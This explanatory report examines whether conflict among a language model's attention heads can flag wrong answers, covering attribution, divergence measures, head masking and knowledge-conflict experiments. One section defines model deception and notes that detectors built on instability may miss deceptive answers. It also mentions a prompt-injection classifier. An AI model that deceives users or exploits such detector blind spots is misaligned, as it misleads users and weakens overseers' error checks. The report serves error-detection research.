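# Disagreement among attention heads as a signal of language-model error

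## What are attention heads, and what would it mean for them to disagree?

Attention heads are small units that work in parallel inside a large language model, which often has many hundreds of them. Each head contributes to the calculation behind every word the model produces. Researchers have proposed treating disagreement among heads, meaning conflict among these contributions, as a warning sign that the model's answer may be wrong. They want such a sign because the finished text reveals little about whether the answer is correct.

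Even the strongest models still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model answers anyway when it does not know the correct answer to a factual question. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. The spread between companies is huge: Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) has Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. (These are shares of the questions a model failed to get right, so they do not mean that half of all answers are wrong.)

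A language model's guesses do more harm when users can't recognize them as guesses. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested whether wrong answers look different from right ones, using the small model that Apple offers app developers for use on its devices. They collected 3,019 short answers that the model had given a confidence of at least 80 out of 100; 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a classifier on 15 features a user can see, including length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, the classifier would rank the wrong one as more suspect about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For three other small models, the figure was between 54% and 64%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the confidence scores for right and wrong answers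 overlap so heavily that confidence looks largely independent of accuracy.

People judge a model's answers about as badly as the classifier does. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers judged them correctly 53.8% of the time. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong answers from roughly 53% to 58%. With 25 people in each group, the smaller rise could be due to chance, but the explanation did not help participants catch mistakes.

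### From a prompt to a prediction

All of that evidence comes from the end of a long calculation, but attention heads operate in the middle. Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It predicts the next token from the vector for the last token, "is". The vector starts out representing little more than that word, so any information about Australia or capitals has to reach it as it passes through the model's layers.

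Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to it and passes it on. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one feed-forward block, for a total of 1,024 heads.

A head moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how the head reads the residual stream at the current and earlier positions, assigns each a weight, gathers information from them and writes the result into the current position. To set the weights, the head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from every position it reads. Positions whose keys match the query better get larger weights. The weights sum to one and make up the head's attention pattern. The head then uses them to average another set of vectors, the "values", and a final matrix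 converts that average into a vector of the same length as the residual stream. In the example, a head might put most of its weight on "Australia" and carry information about the country to "is".

Textbook diagrams usually show the heads' results laid end to end and multiplied by one big matrix. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) sets out why this is the same computation as letting each head add its own vector separately. The feed-forward block comes next. It works on one position at a time, transforms what it finds there and adds a vector of its own. So for each layer:

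new state = old state + the sum of the head outputs + the feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model rescales the final state and scores every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the projection of the final state onto that token's output direction (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, 2025). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

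The final state is a sum, so each token's score is also a sum, and we can measure how much of it came directly from each head. This is called direct logit attribution (a logit is a token's score). Suppose that only three heads contribute to the scores and that "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only candidates. The invented numbers below show how much each head raises Canberra's score relative to Sydney's.

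| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total | Total without head A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared support | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Opposed heads | +5 | −3 | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| One head alone | +3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

A lead of 3 gives Canberra a probability of about 95% in every row. Later layers and the output step read only the running total. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the summation keeps the total update and discards how the components divided it. Two very different divisions can therefore produce the same state and the same probabilities, and no measurement of the output can recover which one occurred. Using disagreement among heads as a signal of error assumes that the discarded information is related to whether the model is wrong.

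### Three meanings of disagreement

Researchers use the word for at least three different things.

Heads can attend to different tokens. Suppose a document says that a firm opened in 1987 and moved to Leeds in 1994, and the question is when it opened. One head may put most of its weight on 1987 and another on 1994, which comparing their attention patterns would reveal. But a head's attention pattern doesn't determine its output. Two heads can attend to the same token and output very different vectors, because each extracts its own kind of information. Heads can also output nearly the same vector while attending to different tokens.

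Heads can also push towards different tokens, as in the row of opposed heads, where head A favours Canberra and head B favours Sydney. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of disagreement. However, direct attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the score. A head in an early layer may have most of its effect by changing the input to later heads, and direct attribution credits that influence to the later heads.

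Or the prediction can change when some heads are missing. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, switch off each head in one layer with a probability of 15%, repeat this with 40 random selections and measure how much the resulting predictions differ. They are looking for tokens to which the model gives high confidence but whose prediction collapses once a particular head is gone. The last column of the table shows the idea. With shared support Canberra survives the loss of head A; with opposed heads the answer flips to Sydney. (In a real model the later layers would react to the missing head, so simple subtraction is only a rough guide.)

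In the bottom row, no head opposes any other, yet removing head A leaves the prediction tied. This fragility shows that the prediction depends on a few heads, which may or may not conflict with each other. A result about one meaning of disagreement therefore doesn't automatically apply to another.

Some difference between heads is also normal. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that this allows the model to capture diverse relationships within the input. Training rewards the whole model's prediction, and the heads develop different functions in the process. A head that mostly attends to the preceding token and a head that attends to earlier mentions of a name will have different attention patterns on almost any sentence, whether the model then writes Canberra or Sydney.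 A difference between heads is therefore not informative by itself, as a split vote would be among experts who had all answered the same question. A useful signal would have to be a departure from the amount or kind of difference the heads show when the model is right.

### Kinds of wrong answer

The signal is supposed to detect errors, meaning outputs that fail to match the correct answer under some grading rule. Which outputs count as errors depends on the rule. For example, a grader that requires identical text will mark "ten cents" wrong if the correct answer is "10 cents", while one that compares meanings will not.

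Hallucination is a looser term. Liang and colleagues use it for generated content that is factually incorrect or unsupported by the supplied context, so a true fact in a summary counts as a hallucination if it is not in the source. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the term for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt. Of the 24 researchers they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, and four said their own papers had done so.

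Confabulation is narrower still. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude misconceptions learned from bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses the same word for nearly the opposite case, a wrong answer that no rephrasing of the question will correct. This report follows Farquhar and colleagues, so a model that says Sydney on one run and Melbourne on the next is confabulating, while a model that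 says Sydney every time has more likely learned a mistake.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) defines deception by behaviour, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs in the person who receives it. A deceptive answer in this sense need not contain an error, because leaving something out or framing a true statement misleadingly also counts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception more strictly, as a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. Under the stricter definition, the model has the truth available in some form while it writes something else, so it is at least reasonable to look for a trace of that mismatch inside the model. The behavioural definition does not guarantee that such a mismatch exists.

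Deception is also more stable than confabulation. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a pattern as deceptive only if it is reproducible and persists across contexts, which distinguishes deception from random error. A detector that responds to instability could therefore catch confabulated answers but miss deceptive answers and learned mistakes.

### Scoring a warning signal

Some signals come from a formula and others from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal values. To build one, researchers might ask a model 1,000 questions, save the residual stream at the last token of each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train the probe to learn which directions in the residual stream go with wrong answers, and test it on new questions. Good performance shows that the saved values contain information about correctness, but not that the language model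 uses it.

Researchers in this field often judge a signal by two numbers, both of which can be explained with four answers. Suppose a signal ranks the answers from most to least suspect, and they turn out to be wrong, right, wrong and right, in that order.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. The four answers make four wrong–right pairs, and the signal orders three of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier that Pandey and colleagues trained on visible features scored 0.55. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers given 90% confidence, for example, are right nine times in ten. Liang and colleagues point out that a score can do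 well on either measure without doing well on the other.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, measures what a user gains by throwing suspect answers away. Start with all four and discard them one at a time, most suspect first. The share of right answers among those left goes from 1/2 to 2/3, back to 1/2, and then to 1, an average of 0.67. Random discarding would average 0.50. A perfect signal would discard both wrong answers first and average 0.79. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the formula, which uses areas under these curves; in this small example the averages stand in for the areas:

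PRR = (signal − random) / (perfect − random) = (0.67 − 0.50) / (0.79 − 0.50) ≈ 0.57

A PRR of zero means the signal is no better than random discarding, and one means it is perfect. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works for answers of graded quality, such as translations and summaries. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes PRR over only the first half of the curve, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of the answers would be impractical in all but a few real applications. In the four-answer example, stopping the curve after two discards cuts PRR from 0.57 to 0.25 with the same signal, so PRR figures from two papers are comparable only if both stop at the same point.

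## How is disagreement between heads measured?

AUROC and PRR can evaluate only signals that assign a number to each answer, so each of the three meanings of disagreement needs a formula.

### Comparing attention patterns

Take one layer, at the moment when the model is about to produce a token. Average the attention patterns of all its heads, then measure how far each head is from that average. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a head with weights pᵢ and a mean pattern with weights mᵢ, it is

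KL(p ‖ m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The average of this over all the heads is the cross-head divergence. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, compute it for models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. They look only at attention to image patches, rescale each head's weights on those patches to sum to one, and average the divergence over layers. Because of this rescaling, a head with 1% of its attention on the image counts as much as a head with 60%, although it probably takes far less information from the image.

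Cross-head divergence is part of a larger quantity, the entropy of the mean pattern. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how widely a distribution is spread, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The relation is exact:

entropy of the mean pattern = mean entropy of the heads + divergence between heads

The heads' average divergence from their mean pattern equals the entropy of the mean pattern minus the heads' mean entropy. If p is a head's pattern and m is the mean pattern, writing the logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/mᵢ as a difference gives a divergence of −H(p) − Σ pᵢ ln mᵢ for that head. Averaged over heads, the first term becomes minus the mean entropy. In the second term, the pᵢ average to mᵢ, which leaves −Σ mᵢ ln mᵢ, the entropy of the mean pattern.

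Suppose a layer has two heads and two tokens to attend to. In one case each head concentrates on a different token, and in the other both heads split their attention evenly between the tokens.

| | Heads at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Both heads at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pattern | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Entropy of the mean pattern | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of the heads | 0.325 | 0.693 |
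| Divergence between heads | 0.368 | 0 |

The mean pattern is the same in both columns, so its entropy is too. But the heads on the left disagree and the heads on the right don't. The entropy of averaged attention therefore cannot by itself show disagreement. Li and colleagues do use it as a first sign of inconsistency between heads, before they compute the divergence, and only the divergence can separate the two cases. (Their entropy also uses the weights before rescaling, so it changes with the total attention that the image receives.)

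The mean entropy of the heads averages how widely each head spreads its attention. It doesn't measure disagreement, because it doesn't compare the heads with each other. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses this kind of within-head measure. So does *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), where "divergence" refers to the difference between each head's attention and a uniform pattern, not between heads.

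Raw divergence values also depend on the number of heads. The maximum for H heads is ln H, which is 0.693 for two heads and 3.47 for 32, so a value of 0.6 would be nearly total disagreement in a layer with two heads but fairly mild disagreement in a layer with 32.

Older studies compared heads two at a time. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between all pairs of heads in BERT and found that heads in the same layer often had similar patterns. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) defines this divergence as the mean KL divergence of the two patterns from their average. For two heads, this is the same as the cross-head divergence, 0.368 in the left column. *DropAttention* (2019) uses the name "Disagreement" for a score based on the cosine similarity between heads' weights, where a smaller score means more diverse heads.

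Another pairwise measure is the overlap score, which adds up the smaller of the two heads' weights on each image patch and divides by the sum of the larger weights. It ranges from 0 for patterns with nothing in common to 1 for identical patterns. The opposed heads in the table score 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. *SAKED* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to a selected group of heads in each layer. Its formula counts each pair once but divides by twice the number of pairs, so a group of identical heads would score 0.5, not 1.

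The selection of heads matters more than the scaling. *SAKED* keeps the heads with the highest sum of two terms, the largest weight on any patch and the entropy of the head's attention map. The stated aim is to find heads with strong, concentrated attention, but a diffuse map has higher entropy. With several hundred patches, entropy can exceed 6, while the largest weight cannot exceed 1. The rule as printed therefore favours heads that spread their attention widely, and the overlap score measures agreement among those heads.

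### From attention to votes

Every measure so far ignores what the heads do with the tokens they attend to. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate the problem with two heads that both attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki", a person's name. Head A gives those words a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki". Head B gives them only 0.08 and adds 1.3. The contribution of one attended token to an answer's score is

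attention weight × (value vector after the head's output matrix · answer's output direction)

so a large weight multiplied by an irrelevant vector still comes to nothing.

To test whether the second factor matters in practice, they ranked heads by how much each wrote towards the correct answer from the relevant passage. They then replaced the query vectors of the top 50 with averages, which disrupts where those heads attend. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, a score for word overlap with the right answer fell from 0.401 to zero. When they ranked heads by attention weight alone, the score fell only to 0.148. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, however, with 20 heads disrupted, ranking by attention weight lowered the score more, to 0.118 compared with 0.369 for the first ranking.

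Summing a head's contributions over every token it attends to gives its direct logit attribution. For measuring conflict, it helps to compare two candidate answers:

head's contribution = head's output vector · (Canberra's output direction − Sydney's output direction)

Using the difference cancels any amount that a head adds equally to every token's score. A head that raised every score by 5, for example, would have a large attribution to Canberra but no effect on the probabilities.

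A positive contribution is a vote for Canberra and a negative one is a vote for Sydney. One simple measure of vote agreement is the share of heads on the winning side, but it counts a head contributing 0.001 the same as one contributing 3. An alternative measure divides the absolute value of the summed contributions by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 when all the contributions have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely.

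| | Heads at +3.0, −2.5, +0.2 | Heads at +0.3, +0.2, +0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Probability of Canberra | 67% | 67% |
| Heads voting for Canberra | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total ÷ sum of absolute contributions | 0.12 | 1 |

The output margin is the same in both columns and the conflict is not.

In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) use a similar measure to study a classifier that labels prompts as benign or as prompt injections (text meant to hijack a language model). They project each head's output onto the direction that separates the two labels, weight the result by how much the head and its layer contribute to the residual stream, and track the positive and negative sums separately. They interpret a total near zero as opposing influences cancelling out. It could also mean that no head contributed much, and the separate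 sums help distinguish the two cases.

Their classifier has only two possible outputs, so those are the two to compare. A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, so someone has to choose which alternative to compare with the answer. If the heads are split between Canberra and Melbourne, comparing Canberra with Sydney may show no disagreement.

A negative vote is also not necessarily a mistake, because lowering the scores of some candidates can be part of a head's function. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a model that places digits in a grid, and describes a head that lowers the scores of digits already in a column and raises those of absent digits.

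### Why adding scores multiplies probabilities

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that converting each head's scores into probabilities and adding up the changes doesn't give the change produced by the whole attention block, because softmax is not linear. Dividing each head's score by the total is unstable, because the shares become extremely large as the total approaches zero. *TPA* instead divides the block's effect among the heads in proportion to the exponential of each head's score. This works for tracing a token's probability back to its sources, but it hides opposition between heads. For example, scores of +3.0, −2.5 and +0.2 would give shares of 93.9%, 0.4% and 5.7%, so the head with the strongly negative score would be counted as making a small positive contribution.

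What the model actually does with the heads' scores is closer to multiplication. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. So if each head's scores pass through softmax separately, giving that head its own distribution, then the distribution from the summed scores is

P(token) = product of the heads' probabilities for that token / sum of such products over all tokens

Statisticians call this a product of experts. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves the identity and works through a toy transformer with two heads and six tokens, given the words "The quick brown". Head 1 adds 1.5 to the score of "fox" and head 2 adds 0.6 to the score of "dog". Separately, head 1 would give "fox" 47.3% and head 2 would give it 14.7%. Averaging them would produce 31%. Multiplying and renormalising produces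 43.5%, because head 2 is nearly indifferent among everything except "dog", and multiplying by a nearly flat distribution changes little. (These figures leave out the feed-forward block and the input embedding, which also add to the scores.)

This rule favors tokens that many heads score highly. A very low score from one head puts a token at a disadvantage but does not rule it out, because the rule selects the token with the largest product, even if that product is small.

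The identity also leads to a measure of disagreement that doesn't require choosing a rival token. With l_h for head h's list of scores and H for the number of heads, it is

D = Σ LSE(l_h) − H × LSE(average of the l_h), where LSE(l) is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all tokens

D is zero exactly when all the separate distributions are identical. In the last table, which has three heads and only two candidates, D is 1.48 for the opposed heads and 0.001 for the others.

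Any measure of disagreement, including one based on votes, depends on how the model is divided into parts. Treating the heads at +3.0 and −2.5 as a single unit gives a contribution of +0.5, which removes the conflict without changing the model's output. Karpowicz shows that any quantity that stays the same under such merging can depend only on the summed scores, so it can't detect internal conflict. Heads are a natural choice of parts because each has its own matrices, but two heads might do one job together. The separate distributions are also a mathematical convenience, since individual heads in a real model don't produce their own predictions.

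### Attribution and causal effect

A head's attribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing the head. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use attribution to shortlist heads but do not assume that it predicts the effect of intervening on them. One reason the two can differ is that the rescaling before the output step depends on the whole final state, so it changes when any head is removed. The other is that later components depend on what earlier heads write.

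*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), which traced wrong plus and minus signs in models' mathematics, found that a head's direct contribution can overstate or understate its effect. In Phi-4, one head directly contributed +2.89 to the wrong sign's lead in determinant problems, more than any feed-forward block. Zeroing the head's output reduced the lead by only 0.46, and a second run did not reproduce even that reduction. In Gemma-3-27B, late heads had direct contributions of about zero, yet on calculus problems, removing one of them lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 and removing another raised it by 0.51. These heads act through later feed-forward blocks, and direct attribution assigns their effect to those blocks. A tally of direct contributions would therefore have given the Phi-4 head a large weight and the Gemma heads almost none.

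Attribution also works less well for heads in early layers, because it projects their outputs onto an output direction that suits the final layer, and the way a model represents information changes from layer to layer. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their score and suggest learning a separate projection for each layer.

When attribution overstates a head's importance, the cause is often self-repair, in which later components make up for a removed head. In a simple example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head adds 0.5 directly to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components restore 0.3.

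Sometimes the rest of the model fully compensates for heads that are removed. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified heads that raise the right name's score, called name movers, and two "negative" heads that lower it. *MURANO* (2026) replaced these heads' outputs, one head at a time, with outputs from an altered prompt. As expected, the right name's lead fell most for the three main name movers and rose most for the two negative heads. But when the outputs of all three name movers were replaced with their averages, the lead rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520.

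*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that the negative heads suppress the name less once the name movers are removed, and that this accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the task. This makes it hard to treat the heads' votes as independent. A head's vote of −2.5 may exist only because another head contributed +3.0, and it would shrink if that other head were missing.

For these reasons, attribution is better for finding candidate heads than for proving what they do. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) first uses attribution to find heads that a misleading example in the prompt can sway, then masks them to check.

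Head masking can also measure disagreement. Kim and colleagues switch off heads at random and score the differences among the resulting predictions by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. As with attention patterns, the score equals the average KL divergence of the masked predictions from their mean. If one mask puts 90% on Canberra and another puts 10%, with the rest on Sydney, the score is 0.368. If Canberra stays at 50% under every mask, the score is zero, because the model's uncertainty does not depend on which heads are present.

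Unlike attribution, masking captures effects through all the later layers. But it doesn't show which heads opposed each other, or whether any did. Self-repair can also hide conflict. If later layers compensate for what was masked, the predictions barely change and the score stays low, however strongly the heads opposed each other.

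## Why would heads conflict when a model is about to be wrong?

All of these measures quantify conflict, but they can predict errors only if heads conflict more when the model is wrong. One reason to expect this is that a model often has two sources for an answer, the text in its prompt and the facts it learned in training. If the sources differ and different heads draw on each, the heads will push towards different answers, at least one of which is wrong.

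### Copying against recall

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, created a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory by putting a false statement before a question. They typically told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland, so it could either copy London or recall Warsaw. They used direct logit attribution to find heads that consistently raised one answer's score relative to the other's. In Pythia-1.4b, a small research model with 384 heads, one head in layer 15 stood out for favouring the memorised capital. They called heads like this one "memory heads" and those that favoured the city in the prompt "in-context heads".

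They then multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7, which reverses and weakens the head's contribution. Over nearly 63,000 prompts, the share of answers that gave the city in the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that gave the memorised capital fell from 43% to 4%. The remaining answers gave neither. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%.

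The head also seems to have a narrow role. On a dataset covering many kinds of facts, the same intervention made the model give more answers that matched neither source. Yu and colleagues found that the head mostly promotes geographical words, so it seems to supply place names rather than separate true statements from false ones.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found whole groups of such heads in the later layers, where their outputs combine at the last token of the prompt. Removing the heads that most favoured the false statement raised the average share of memorised answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing the heads that most favoured memory raised the share of answers copied from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The two groups compete in the sense that, with either one removed, the model usually gives the answer the other favours.

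But memory heads and copying heads can also oppose each other when the model correctly answers Warsaw. Copying was always the mistake in these prompts because their statements were all false. If the document were up to date and the model's memory outdated, the memory heads would push towards the wrong answer. This conflict therefore shows that the sources differ, but not which source is right or whether the model followed it.

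Heads that favour different answers may still have similar attention patterns. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued with the false answer in 96% of them. All of the most active heads attended to the false answer in the prompt ("Google" in this example), whichever answer they favoured. Those that favoured the true answer ("Apple") worked mainly by lowering the false answer's score rather than by raising the true answer's. Comparing attention patterns could therefore miss the conflict between these heads.

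*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated the work and confirmed the specialised heads in GPT-2 small and in the larger Pythia-6.9B. It is less clear what the heads that favour Apple respond to. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises the possibility that they suppress copying in general, and so would lower Apple's score if the prompt had correctly said that Apple developed the iPhone. Their opposition would then indicate that the model is copying, whether or not the copied statement is true.

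Heads also don't keep the same role from one prompt to the next. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time. When the prompt contained a one-sentence false statement, removing any of four influential heads raised the probability of the false answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When the prompt instead presented the false answer in a coherent, persuasive paragraph, removing one of those four heads lowered that probability by 0.17, and removing another lowered it by 0.13. Useful interventions also interfered with each other. With the persuasive paragraph, combining the three best interventions raised the probability of the right answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but combining ten raised it only to 0.14.

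All of this work concerns prompts that contradict what the model learned. A closed-book question, such as the one about Australia's capital, includes no document that could contradict the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists a separate kind of conflict, within the model's own knowledge, which shows up as different answers when the same question is rephrased. Heads could plausibly compete there too, with some recalling Canberra and others Sydney, but the experiments on copying and recall don't test this.

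### Heads that drive and resist a hallucination

Research on models that take both images and text links opposing heads to wrong answers more directly. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with a false premise, such as a question that assumes there is a dog in a picture without one. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it went along with the premise. They tested Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

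To find the heads responsible, they ran each model twice on the same image, once with the misleading question and once with a neutral one. They measured the hallucinated answer's lead as the logarithm of its probability divided by the right answer's probability. They then repeated the misleading run but gave one head the output it had produced in the neutral run, a technique they call path patching. The head's score is the amount by which the lead falls:

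head's score = lead in the misleading run − lead after patching the head

Suppose that, on a misleading question, the model gives the hallucinated answer a probability of 60% and the right answer 20%. The lead is ln(60/20), or about 1.10. If patching one head brings both answers to 40%, the lead falls to zero and the head scores +1.10. Heads with a positive average score over 256 questions are called driving heads, because their normal behaviour on misleading questions favours the hallucination, and heads with a negative average are called resisting heads.

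In every model, the driving scores added up to more than the resisting scores, by a factor of 1.51 on average. Resistance was also concentrated in fewer heads. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of total resistance, compared with 14.0% of total drive for the top five driving heads.

Almost any head will have a score slightly above or below zero, so the division into two groups is partly a matter of definition. Some imbalance is also expected, since the misleading question presumably raises the hallucinated answer's lead. And because the scores are averages over all 256 questions, they don't show whether the imbalance is larger on the questions that a model gets wrong.

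In a better test, Jiang and colleagues removed groups of heads, by setting them to zero, while the models answered 500 new questions. All five models hallucinated less without the driving heads and more without the resisting heads. Removing the same number of random heads made little difference. On a larger test set, removing between 30 and 64 driving heads reduced the hallucination rate by between 4.6 percentage points (Qwen3-VL) and 26.2 points (InternVL3). The same heads mattered for false premises about objects' attributes and relations, although the researchers had found them using only premises about which objects were present. InternVL3 still accepted 43% of the false premises without its driving heads, so those heads can't be the whole cause.

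A probe trained on the outputs of the resisting heads distinguished misleading questions from neutral ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. The probe detects conflict between the question and the image, but it is a poor predictor of whether the model will hallucinate. Qwen2.5-VL went along with only 29% of the misleading questions about objects, so even a perfect detector of misleading questions would also flag the 71% that did not mislead the model.

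### Abandoning a right answer

A model can also give the right answer and then abandon it. In *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025) hid a fact in a long, unrelated text and asked Llama-3.1-8B a question about it. When the model answered correctly, they asked whether it was sure and allowed only "yes" or "no". It kept the right answer 67.5% of the time.

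They first tested retrieval heads, which copy information out of the text. If these heads kept the answer stable, masking them should have made the model drop it more often than masking random heads did, but it didn't. They then looked for heads that attended strongly to the words "yes" or "no" when the model abandoned a right answer, ranked them, and masked the highest-ranked ones.

| Heads masked | Right answers kept |
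|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Top 5 | 82.5% |
| Top 10 | 78.0% |
| Top 15 | 72.8% |
| Top 20 | 54.0% |

Masking five of the 1,024 heads improved the model's performance substantially. Masking more erased the gain, and with 20 masked the model did worse than with none masked, so some of the lower-ranked heads probably help it keep right answers.

Masking these heads might simply make the model more likely to reply "yes". To test this, Singha Roy and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation, so that the correct reply was "no". The model replied "no" every time, with or without masking. This rules out a strong bias towards "yes", but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed if the model was very confident about these cases. The 400 test cases also used only five hidden facts, and the researchers report that masking involved trade-offs on other tasks.

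They suggest that the heads may carry conflicting signals about whether to keep the answer. But they chose the heads by what those heads attended to, and did not measure whether the heads disagreed more just before the model changed its answer. The experiment links a few heads to a particular error, but does not show that disagreement among heads is linked to it.

### Dissent as normal behaviour

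The false statements, false premises and challenges in these experiments all put a conflict into the prompt. To use disagreement as a warning on ordinary prompts, we also need to know how much heads disagree when nothing is wrong.

Attention heads disagree a lot, partly because they do different jobs. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita and colleagues (2019) found that some heads in translation models attend to neighbouring words, some follow grammatical relations and some pick out rare words. They also removed 38 of the 48 heads in one model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and lost only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) also removed a large share of heads from trained models without much loss. If removing a head hardly affects the prediction, training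 does little to bring its output into line with the others, and its disagreement is weak evidence about whether the answer is right.

Jian Li and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, trained translation models with an added term in the objective that rewarded differences between heads. They tried rewarding differences in the value vectors, the attended positions and the outputs, and translation improved. High disagreement in a model trained this way is therefore partly intended.

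Some heads routinely oppose the leading answer. *Copy Suppression* explains how one of these negative heads works in GPT-2 small. If earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's score, which keeps the model from copying too readily. The head can therefore strongly oppose a correct answer that earlier layers strongly support. A measure that counts this opposition as conflict could then report more conflict for an answer that deserves more confidence.

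Routine disagreement among heads can be measured in TabPFNv2, a model for tables. It fills in a row's missing label, such as whether a patient has diabetes, by comparing the row with others whose labels are known. In one late layer, its six heads concentrate their attention on a handful of labelled rows. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) treats the total weight that a head places on the rows of each class as its vote. The average of the six votes matches the model's probabilities well, with a mean correlation of 0.89 over 49 datasets.

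The heads' separate votes match the model's output much less well. In the table below, 1 means a head's votes rise and fall exactly with the model's output, and a negative number means the head tends to favour classes the model gives low probability. The last row gives the accuracy lost when the researchers removed that head, in percentage points averaged over ten datasets.

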